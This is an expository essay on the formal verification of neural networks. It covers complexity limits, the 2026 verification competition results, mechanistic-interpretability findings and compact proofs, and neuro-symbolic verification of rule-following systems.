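NP-completeness leaves open how much time the worst cases take. For a more definite answer, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of roughly

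2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)),

in which the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, however small. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that does this, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies' results have machine-checked proofs.

This removes the support for results that assumed the hypothesis, including one about verification. Enumerating all the regions of a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n units each takes time that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese and colleagues had concluded that this is essentially optimal under the hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that it takes a very long time to find large cliques, groups of points in a graph that are all connected to one another, and they showed how to turn a clique problem into a question about a small ReLU network.

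The second step still holds, so a much faster verifier would give a much faster way to find cliques, but the hypothesis no longer gives a reason to think that no such way exists. There may still be none, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they never depended on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also prove results suggesting that the exponential growth in running time can't be confined to the number of inputs. These results rest on a weaker assumption, which used to follow from the hypothesis and now needs separate support.

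The new algorithm will not make any verifier faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in any computer's memory. The algorithm is for 3-SAT and its close relatives, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because restating that problem in 3-SAT takes too many extra variables. It presumably gives nothing new for large neural networks either, because their arithmetic would need a great many variables.

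### Texts of any length

The ReLU networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer can take texts of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a whole text and can classify it. Their basic question is whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

Many verification tasks contain this question. For instance, an encoder might be required to accept only texts in which every key has a value after it. A counterexample is a text that the encoder accepts even though some key has no value after it, so proving the property means proving that no such text exists.

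How hard the question is depends on the length of the texts and the precision of the arithmetic:

| Texts | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | Exact | Undecidable |
| Any length | Precision grows slowly (logarithmically) with the text | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Any computable kind | Decidable, but NP-complete or worse |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

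Sälzer and colleagues use a tiling puzzle for the undecidable cases. They build encoders that accept a text only if it spells out a correct solution, and no algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether it has one. Ordinary programs with unlimited memory raise the same kind of problem. The encoders in the proof are fairly simple, but they attend only to the highest-scoring tokens and need a suitable way of encoding positions.

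With a limit on the length, one can at least try every text. The problem is NP-complete if one measures running time against the limit n itself. Measured against the number of digits in n, it is NEXPTIME-complete. (A limit of a million has only seven digits, so the second measure makes the same search look much worse.)

Every computer that runs a transformer uses numbers with a fixed number of bits, which has a similar effect to limiting the length. The problem is then decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check, and it is a theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of them. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis, and the events of October 2026 didn't change it.

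These results rule out a verifier that is automatic, sound, complete and fast for every encoder. As with Rice's theorem, a particular encoder may still be easy to verify, and a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is possible.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition shows what existing tools can verify. The organisers ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before, when only seven verifiers were ranked (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

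The table shows the four best verifiers of 2026 and a deliberately simple one. Each of the 24 sets of problems was worth up to 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
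| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

SuperSimple looks for counterexamples, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the problem. It never splits a problem into cases. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner but only about a quarter as many proofs. Splitting doesn't explain all of the difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, but the pattern is what one would expect, since only proofs have to cover every input.

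Vibecheck came second, although its developers had spent only two months on it and had Anthropic's Claude write the code. The winner gave one incorrect result, on a set of problems that its own team had designed, with well-hidden counterexamples, to expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues would like verifiers to eventually output proofs that another program can check, so that users needn't trust the verifier.

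The share of solved problems says little about networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose which ones to include. Nearly a third of them come from a single set of small networks. It is more informative to look at the sets separately:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
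| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Network size alone clearly doesn't determine how hard verification is, since α,β-CROWN had no trouble with the largest network but a lot with the tiny transformers. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. For VGG16, the permitted changes range from a single pixel to the whole image, and changing only a few pixels probably leaves most units with a fixed sign. The verifiers also had about 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem but only 100 seconds for each transformer problem.

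The transformers classify small images and have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The proposers also removed the problems that simple bounds could solve and those for which they found a counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining problems. But with the known counterexamples removed, a program that always returned "true" could have got the same result. ACT also made 10 errors on other problems, so the 123 proofs reported by α,β-CROWN are a safer guide to how many of these problems can be verified.

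Network verification has improved substantially. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, a single proof could take days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Many of the specifications in the competition are for local robustness, but some cover much more. In one set of 12 problems about controllers for physical systems, the property has to hold for every state within a bounded space, not just near a few examples. Three verifiers solved all 12. The controller networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 weights.

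Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. This requires no added symbols, but it can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If each colour value may change by up to 2/255, one network gets 84% of the test photographs right, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both right and robust on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for another network are 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. Across six of the specially trained networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts still ran out of time at 1,000 seconds.

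A network's internal organisation also affects how hard it is to verify, even when it makes no difference to the network's behaviour. ReluSplitter takes a network and produces another that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces units whose sign is fixed with units whose sign is uncertain. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 of the problems made this way, but SuperSimple solved only 52. The organisation that makes verification easier doesn't have to be symbolic, because a unit with a fixed sign needs no splitting, whatever it represents.

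### From a sentence to a box of numbers

The competition also has a set of language problems called safeNLP. One of its two networks is supposed to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. To make a problem, the designers take such a question and generate many variants by changing its spelling, words or phrasing. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in 30-dimensional space. The designers then take the smallest box that contains all of these points. The specification is that the network must classify every point in the box correctly.

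α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers infinitely many points, but it may miss a paraphrase that nobody generated, because its point could lie outside the box. Conversely, a counterexample might be a point that no sentence produces. And the verified network is a classifier with about 4,000 weights. The much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers remains unverified.

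So even a perfect score here doesn't establish that the system recognises the question however someone asks it. The problem lies in translating "means the same" into a box.

### Which obstacles would symbols remove?

Four things separate these results from a guarantee about a frontier language model, and symbols would help with them to very different degrees.

The most obvious limit is size. The model with 30 billion weights that Zhang and colleagues trained isn't a frontier model, but it is over 200 times as large as VGG16 and about 400,000 times as large as the transformers in the competition. Computing interval bounds is feasible even for very large models, because it takes little more computation than running the network. But the bounds tend to get looser with every layer, and each additional unit is another that the verifier may have to split into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues,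 NeuralSAT's developers have begun to work on better bounds for large GPT models. Symbols would help if they made the system much smaller, or divided it into parts that one could check separately, as with the interpreter that needed 1,103 checks for infinitely many sentences. But a symbolic system with billions of interacting rules might be no easier to verify than a network.

The arithmetic in a transformer is another obstacle. In a ReLU network, the calculation becomes linear once a verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input. But attention uses exponentials and multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and no finite number of splits makes such a calculation linear. The bounds lose information here as well. If a and b are both in [−1, 1], so is their product, but if b happens to equal a, the product is a² and can't be negative. A system that applied discrete rules would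 avoid this problem, but a verifier would still have to distinguish cases, and 3-SAT shows how hard that can be even with only "and", "or" and "not".

Explicit symbols could help most with the length of the input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens, and current models accept much longer ones. A proof by induction, like the one for the interpreter, covers all lengths at once. It needs rules that apply at every depth of nesting in a sentence, and explicit symbols make such rules possible but don't guarantee them.

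The last obstacle is that nobody has a specification for most of what people want from a language model. The competition's specification format became much more expressive in 2026, and can now describe nonlinear conditions and relations between several networks. A precise condition could require that a model never output a certain password. But the model could comply and still give enough hints for someone to guess the password, and nobody knows how to write a formula that covers every helpful hint. Nor does anyone know how to write one for requirements such as not misleading the user or not giving dangerous medical advice. Engineers can at least write useful partial requirements for a small aircraft controller, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. A language model's inputs are tokens, and whether an answer is misleading depends on what the tokens mean and on what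 the user already believes.

A chatbot that followed explicit symbolic rules would be easier to read, but to prove that it never misleads people, someone would still have to define what counts as misleading in every conversation it might have.

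## Does structure found inside a network make proofs easier?

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it take millions of times less computation, but the clearest demonstrations involve very small networks. Researchers have also found mechanisms in language models that resemble symbol processing, some with reusable parts. But the evidence for these mechanisms comes from samples of inputs, and they account for the models' behaviour only approximately, so a proof can't assume that they always work.

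The search for such mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers use a network's weights and activations to try to work out what algorithm it runs. One of their main tools is patching, in which they run the network on two inputs that differ in some respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as they would expect if those activations represented the difference.

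### Following a variable

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to run short programs. A shortened example is

k = 2, j = k, b = j, w = j,

followed by a question about the value of w. The network has to go from w to j and from j to k, ignoring b, and answer 2. The real programs had 16 assignments and chains of up to four steps. After training, the network got over 99.9% of new programs right.

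To see how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched vectors from the changed run into the original one. In most programs, the number moved from the end of one assignment to the end of the next as it passed through the layers. The attention in each layer consists of several "heads", each with its own weights, and one head took part in both the second and third steps. The network therefore reuses at least some of its machinery, as one would hope if it had learned a general rule.

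They also found that the vectors store names and values separately, though nobody built this into the network. Each vector has 512 numbers, and 10 directions within that space carry the value while 26 others carry the variable's name. Swapping only the value directions between two programs had the intended effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. The name works much like an address in a computer's memory, and the value like the content stored there.

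But early in training, the network favoured numbers in the first two lines of the program, which gave it 56% accuracy because long chains tend to start there. It learned the general mechanism later but kept the first-line shortcut. In the finished network, when the answer is on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the number mostly goes straight to the output without passing along the chain.

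The interpreter that needed only 1,103 checks was easy to verify because it had no hidden special cases, but this trained network has one. A proof by induction along the chain would cover only the general mechanism, so a full proof would also have to show that the shortcut never produces a wrong answer. The account of the general mechanism is also incomplete, because in programs with four steps the patching experiments could not trace the number past the second step.

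### Who loves pie?

Pretrained language models have to do something similar when they track who did what in a text. Several earlier studies concluded that they do it by position. If pie were mentioned in the second clause, a model asked who loves pie would identify that position and retrieve the person from that clause.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with pairs of texts like these:

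| Clause | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The first text ends with a question about what Tim loves, and the second with a question about what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves its answer to the second question, the researchers copy its final vector into the run on the first text. If the vector means "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it is a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

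The model used all three mechanisms. With lists of 20 clauses, position worked well at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the signal was blurred and the model often picked something from a neighbouring clause. The other two mechanisms made up for this to differing degrees. The model relied mainly on the item it was asked about when the answer came last in its clause, and mainly on the direct pointer when the answer came first. This is partly because a transformer of this type processes text from left to right, so information about "tea" can't flow back to the earlier word "Tim".

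A formula that mixes all three mechanisms predicted one small model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely. The mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion weights.

These models bind items together, but they use different mixtures of mechanisms to answer "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?", and the mixture changes with the item's position in the list. An inductive proof needs each step to work like the one before. If the signal becomes less precise as the list grows, a result about lists of 20 items doesn't carry over to lists of 21.

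### Rules about A and B

Some mechanisms are more abstract. Suppose a model is given "cat dog cat" and then "sun hat". If it has learned the pattern ABA, it should continue with "sun". If the first three words are instead "cat dog dog" (ABB), it should continue with "hat". The particular words don't matter, so a model can't succeed by relying on which words usually go together.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, which answered 95% correctly after two examples. They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers mark each word by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in later layers then look up the word with that role in the unfinished example.

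Yang and colleagues patched between examples such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" to distinguish roles from words. Both end in "cat", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Patching the early and middle heads shifted the model towards the other pattern's answer. When they disabled the most important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They could disable almost all of the other heads before that happened.

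Yang and colleagues see this as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network seems to have acquired the ability by developing its own form of symbol processing. But the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular words. This might explain why a problem's content can affect how well a model reasons. The patching experiments also used 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. That is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but someone proving a guarantee has to know what happens in the other 5% of cases.

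In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ask whether the transformer's design is responsible for these mechanisms. They trained small networks on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, and measured the "flip rate", which is how often they could switch a network's answer by replacing its average internal activity for one pattern with that for the other. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000.

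The next experiment shows how little one can infer from a good score. Li and Webb reserved some tokens for role A and others for role B during training. When every token was reserved, a network did not need to compare the tokens in the example, because the third token alone revealed the pattern. Whatever the proportion of reserved tokens, networks scored almost perfectly on data like their training data. But the flip rate fell from 98% with no reserved tokens to almost 0% when all were reserved. The networks trained with every token reserved also failed when the roles were reversed if the vocabulary had only 100 tokens, but they handled the reversal if it had 10,000.

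Changing the design made much less difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that look useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or more. It was 100% in a network with no attention, which is about as plain as a connectionist network can be. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the architecture permits both kinds of network, and shows that training can reliably produce the kind they wanted.

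But "symbolic" may be too strong a word for what the flip rate detects. A network that stored only a yes-or-no answer to "is this ABA?" would flip just as well. Li and Webb acknowledge that it is an open question how the network without attention implements its solution, and that their transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of heads found in Llama.

### Information that the output doesn't reflect

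A network can also contain useful structure and still give wrong answers. Vegner and colleagues point out that this can happen if one part of a system represents things systematically but a part between it and the output does not. They compare it to a child who has an ability but doesn't show it in a particular test.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) looked for such a gap in 12 language models from four families. One test checks whether models can identify which conclusions follow from an adjective and a noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Another test checks whether models wrongly treat a turncoat as a kind of coat.

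A simple classifier trained to read the right answer from a model's internal vectors did better than chance in every family. The models' own answers were much less consistent. On a test of whether adding an adjective preserves a sentence's meaning, the basic version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

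These scores probably understate what the models could do. On the test with the elephant, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a program would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Those models may have been unable to process questions in that format at all. The models are also old and fairly small. However, a classifier can find information that the model itself never uses, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge. Even when a classifier can read off the right answer, the model may not have built that answer from separate representations of "small" and "elephant". A proof therefore requires both finding the right information inside the network and tracing it to the output.

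### Does combining numbers destroy the parts?

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, thinks the search for structure inside networks is hopeless. In a post for Communications of the ACM, he argues that explanation requires semantics, that semantics requires a way to recover the parts of a whole, and that networks make this impossible. He attributes the last two premises to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A symbolic system keeps a record of how it combined the parts, so one can always recover them. In a network, Saba says, the parts are lost once the network has added them up. His example is a unit with two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give this output, so he concludes that nobody can extract any meaning from it.

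The example correctly shows that one unit's output doesn't determine its inputs. But training has fixed the weights, and anyone who runs the network can record the inputs. Several units together can also preserve information that one unit loses. If one computes x₁ + x₂ and gets 0.87, and another computes x₁ − x₂ and gets 0.13, then x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 0.37. Smolensky's tensor products rely on the same fact, and Wu and colleagues' swaps of names and values show that a trained network can keep such parts separable. Symbolic programs lose information too, since a program that outputs 5 could have added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

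Even if Saba were right about explanation, guarantees would still be possible, because verifiers that compute bounds already work without explanations of the network.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much structure found inside a network helps with proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with one attention head, and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

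The claim to be proved has the form "this network is correct on at least X per cent of all possible sequences". Unlike the specifications that verifiers usually handle, it allows some errors but covers every possible input rather than only those near a few examples.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so one can prove such a claim by trying them all. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, and then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 49, the 50 still gets about 53% of the attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only in the 2,401 sequences where all four numbers are that small.

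The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 50, 20, 37, 41 and some wrong answer, and ignore the order of the numbers, which has little effect. For a given last number, each number n in the sequence adds a term T(n) to the wrong answer's lead over the right one. The network avoids this wrong answer if

T(50) + T(20) + T(37) + T(41) < 0.

The simpler sequences 50, 20, 20, 41 and 50, 37, 37, 41 have the sums T(50) + 2T(20) + T(41) and T(50) + 2T(37) + T(41). The sum for the original sequence is the average of these two, so it is negative if both of them are. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It also computes each part of the network's calculation once and reuses the results.

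This saves work in the same way as checking words instead of sentences, because each number makes its own contribution and the contributions combine in a known way. However, the proof doesn't count some sequences that the network gets right, either because a simpler sequence fails or because the proof assumes the least favourable order.

Another group of proofs avoids going through every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this idea, which, with the other two strategies, makes 102. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

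| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Avoid combinations of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A variant with a crude approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input and loses less than five percentage points. The advantage also grows with the length of the sequence. Going from four numbers to five multiplies the operations needed to try every input by about 80, but those needed for the second proof by only about 1.6. Reducing the number of operations further, to two million, saves much less and loses another 25 points.

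The proofs hold even if people have misunderstood the network. Gross and colleagues prove that each of their calculations gives a true lower bound for any weights. If a network doesn't work in the expected way, the bound will be low but still true. This answers the worry about hidden shortcuts, because an exception in the weights can't make the bound false. It also explains how the same strategies could serve 151 different networks, each of which needed its own calculation but not a new proof.

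### Why small errors add up

The last row of the table shows what happens when a proof replaces part of a network with a crude approximation. Unless more is known about the error this introduces, the proof has to cover the worst effect the error could have.

The attention scores, for example, come from multiplying four tables of weights, and the result is very nearly a single simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The strongest component of the result is about 620 times as large as the next one. If a proof simplifies the finished result, the error is small. Simplifying each of the four tables first and skipping the full multiplication would take less computation. Each table's error is again small, but when Gross and colleagues assumed that the four errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so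 the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

To see why the gap is so large, suppose 10,000 errors of size 0.01 are added together. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 1, but if they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A network with many layers makes this worse, because each layer can in principle magnify the errors from the one before.

A proof can't rely on the typical figure, because the errors are fixed numbers in the trained weights and some input might make them add up instead of cancelling. Ruling that out requires either a reason why they cancel or the full calculation that the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, and that the errors cancel only because they have no structure. They suggest settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would not be proofs.

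A network could follow a rule on every input and still be hard to prove anything about, because there is no short explanation of why the part of its weights that doesn't implement the rule is harmless. This lack of structure is less obvious than the gaps that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### From finding the largest number to adding

The networks in this experiment had only attention, but most transformers also have layers of units that apply the ReLU or a similar function. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with a layer of ReLU units. The network adds two numbers, starting again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

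Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they had checked what the ReLU units do only by trying all the inputs. Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and the total comes close to the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

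where a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k sets how fast the angle changes, and φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The network combines several values of k so that wrong answers don't score equally well.

Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an approximation, so Yip and colleagues could bound the output of the ReLU units without running every pair of numbers through the network. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They set a modest standard for success, accepting any error bound smaller than the average size of the integral. A bound on this part of the network also does not yet prove that the whole network adds correctly.

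The structure found in this network has little to do with constituent structure. No part of the network stands for a rule of addition that applies to symbols for a and b, and the proof relies on trigonometry instead. Any kind of structure can make a proof shorter if someone can describe it briefly and bound the exceptions.

Compact proofs can also expose a mistaken explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams whose explanations of the same network both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The teams were studying networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group (for example, by carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both teams had missed much of the internal structure, and proposed an account that unifies their explanations.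 Compact proofs based on this account gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to work in the proposed way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising partly because an explanation that merely sounds right gets a poor bound.

### Turning a transformer into an automaton

One can try to replace the whole network with something easier to analyse, rather than explain its parts. Agarwal and colleagues propose using a weighted automaton, which keeps a short list of numbers as its state. Each token has a fixed matrix, and the automaton multiplies its state by that matrix when the token arrives. At the end it computes one output number from the state. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for such machines, including ones that check whether two are equivalent.

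To find out how long the list must be, one makes a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and enters the network's output for the two joined together. Take a function that counts how often the letter a occurs. For the beginnings and endings "", "a" and "aa", the table is

| | "" | "a" | "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **""** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **"a"** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
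| **"aa"** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first, and any further rows would also be combinations of the first two. The automaton's state therefore needs only two numbers, and one can calculate its matrices from the table. If a network's table is only approximately this simple, the automaton approximates the network.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the automaton's error for a transformer with one layer. If the table covers beginnings and endings of up to θ tokens, the bound for any text of up to θ tokens depends on how much the simplified table differs from the real one. They assume only that longer texts are rare. Longer texts with a total probability of at most δ add at most 2δ to the overall error. The guarantee therefore does not bound the error on any particular long text, which could still lead to a disastrous output.

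The method takes too much computation to use on anything like a real language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 billion texts of up to two tokens, so even for θ = 2 the table has about 10²⁰ entries. Filling it in requires running the network on every text of up to four tokens. These include all the texts of up to two tokens that the individual error bounds cover, so for a single requirement about those texts, it would take less computation to test them all. Agarwal and colleagues say they haven't tried the method on real transformers because the computation grows exponentially. They hope for algorithms that don't need the full table. Such an algorithm would have to exploit some regularity in the network, so one would still have to ask whether that regularity exists and how to prove it.

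### Can anyone explain a large model well enough?

Llama3-70B has more than eight million times as many weights as the networks that find the largest of four numbers, and nobody has described it as completely. The three groups of heads that Yang and colleagues identified account for one simple task. Yip and colleagues cite two 2024 studies with evidence that a common way of breaking activations into interpretable features misses some of the structure of the frontier models of the time.

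A complete account may still be possible, and AI systems that do research may well find mechanisms much faster than people have. A proof can also do without a complete account by assuming the worst about whatever remains unexplained. But in networks with 8,300 weights whose main mechanism was fully known, that assumption reduced a guarantee of 95% to almost nothing. In a large language model, most of the weights would currently be unexplained.

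## Are systems that combine networks and symbols easier to verify?

Engineers can prove more about a network when they surround it with symbolic components, but this rarely makes the network itself easier to verify. For example, they can prove that a car will never leave the road, which they could not prove from the network's weights alone. Part of that proof is still about the weights, though, and needs the same kind of verifier as a network on its own. Verification becomes much easier when a decision tree or a short program replaces the network, but so far this has worked mainly on small tasks.

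### What proponents hope for

Many industrial AI systems consist of modules that engineers built separately, with no formal guarantee of what the modules do together. Chiatti and colleagues hope that explicit reasoning can provide that guarantee. Assurance is one of their four "RAIL" principles (the others are reasoning, interfacing and learning), and they rank systems by their level of assurance. Networks trained without stated requirements rank lowest. Networks penalised during training for breaking a rule rank higher, as do networks with a final layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. Networks whose design ensures that they meet the requirements rank highest.

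They think that stronger assurance requires more explicit reasoning. For example, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is limited to legal moves, whereas a proof checker confirms AlphaProof's whole result. But they also count networks with built-in symmetries as having assurance by design, even though such networks needn't contain any symbols. They concede that scaling these guarantees to complex real-world systems is an open problem, and that their scales still lack formal definitions and metrics. The case for symbols therefore depends on how well particular designs can be verified.

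### From traffic rules to arithmetic

In one common design, a network turns raw input into symbols and a logical reasoner draws conclusions from them. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify systems of this kind in which the reasoning is probabilistic. In their main example, two networks process the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. The other divides the probability between accelerating and braking. The system then computes how probable it is that these outputs obey two rules:

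- If there is a red light or a car in front, brake.
- Either accelerate or brake, but not both.

Suppose the networks output 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking. Braking obeys the rules whatever is on the road, so it contributes 0.7. Accelerating obeys them only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3. Since accelerating and braking are one exclusive choice, the two contributions add up:

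0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724.

With many symbols, it would take too long to go through every combination for every image. Knowledge compilation avoids this by converting the rules, once, into a circuit that the system can reuse. In the circuit, "and" becomes multiplication, "or" becomes addition, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The compiler can't simply swap the operations, because "red light or car in front" would then get a probability of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. It first rewrites the condition so that the options exclude each other, as in "a red light, or no red light but a car in front". This gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is correct. For the two driving rules, the result is

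p = (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake.

The circuit only adds, subtracts and multiplies, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the networks as a few extra layers and give the combined network to an ordinary network verifier. The verifier has to prove that p stays above 0.5 for every image that differs from a given one by at most a stated amount. The rules are now arithmetic like the rest of the network, and the verifier does not use their logical form.

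This makes it possible to prove something about red lights and braking instead of a single network's labels, but the property is weaker than it sounds. A system that always brakes satisfies it perfectly. A system can also satisfy it while doing what the first rule forbids. Suppose the outputs are 0.51 for a red light, 0 for a car in front, 0.51 for accelerating and 0.49 for braking. Then p is 0.49 × 0.51 + 0.49, or about 0.74. A car that acted on the likelier option would accelerate, even though its own detector rated a red light as more likely than not. (Nor does the proof show that the "red light" output responds to red lights.)

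### Why exact answers are harder than for a network alone

Suppose a verifier has found that, over all the permitted images, the output r for a red light is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the output c for a car in front is between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of at least one of them is r + (1 − r) × c. Interval arithmetic puts it between 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 and 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.54. But each bound uses two different values of r, and the exact range is 0.37 to 0.52.

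Such a formula is linear in each variable when the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur when every variable is at one end of its range. With n symbols there are 2ⁿ such corners, and in the worst case finding the exact range means trying them all. Each corner requires computing the probability that the rules hold, which is a weighted count of the combinations that satisfy them. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P, and computer scientists believe they are much harder than finding a single solution.

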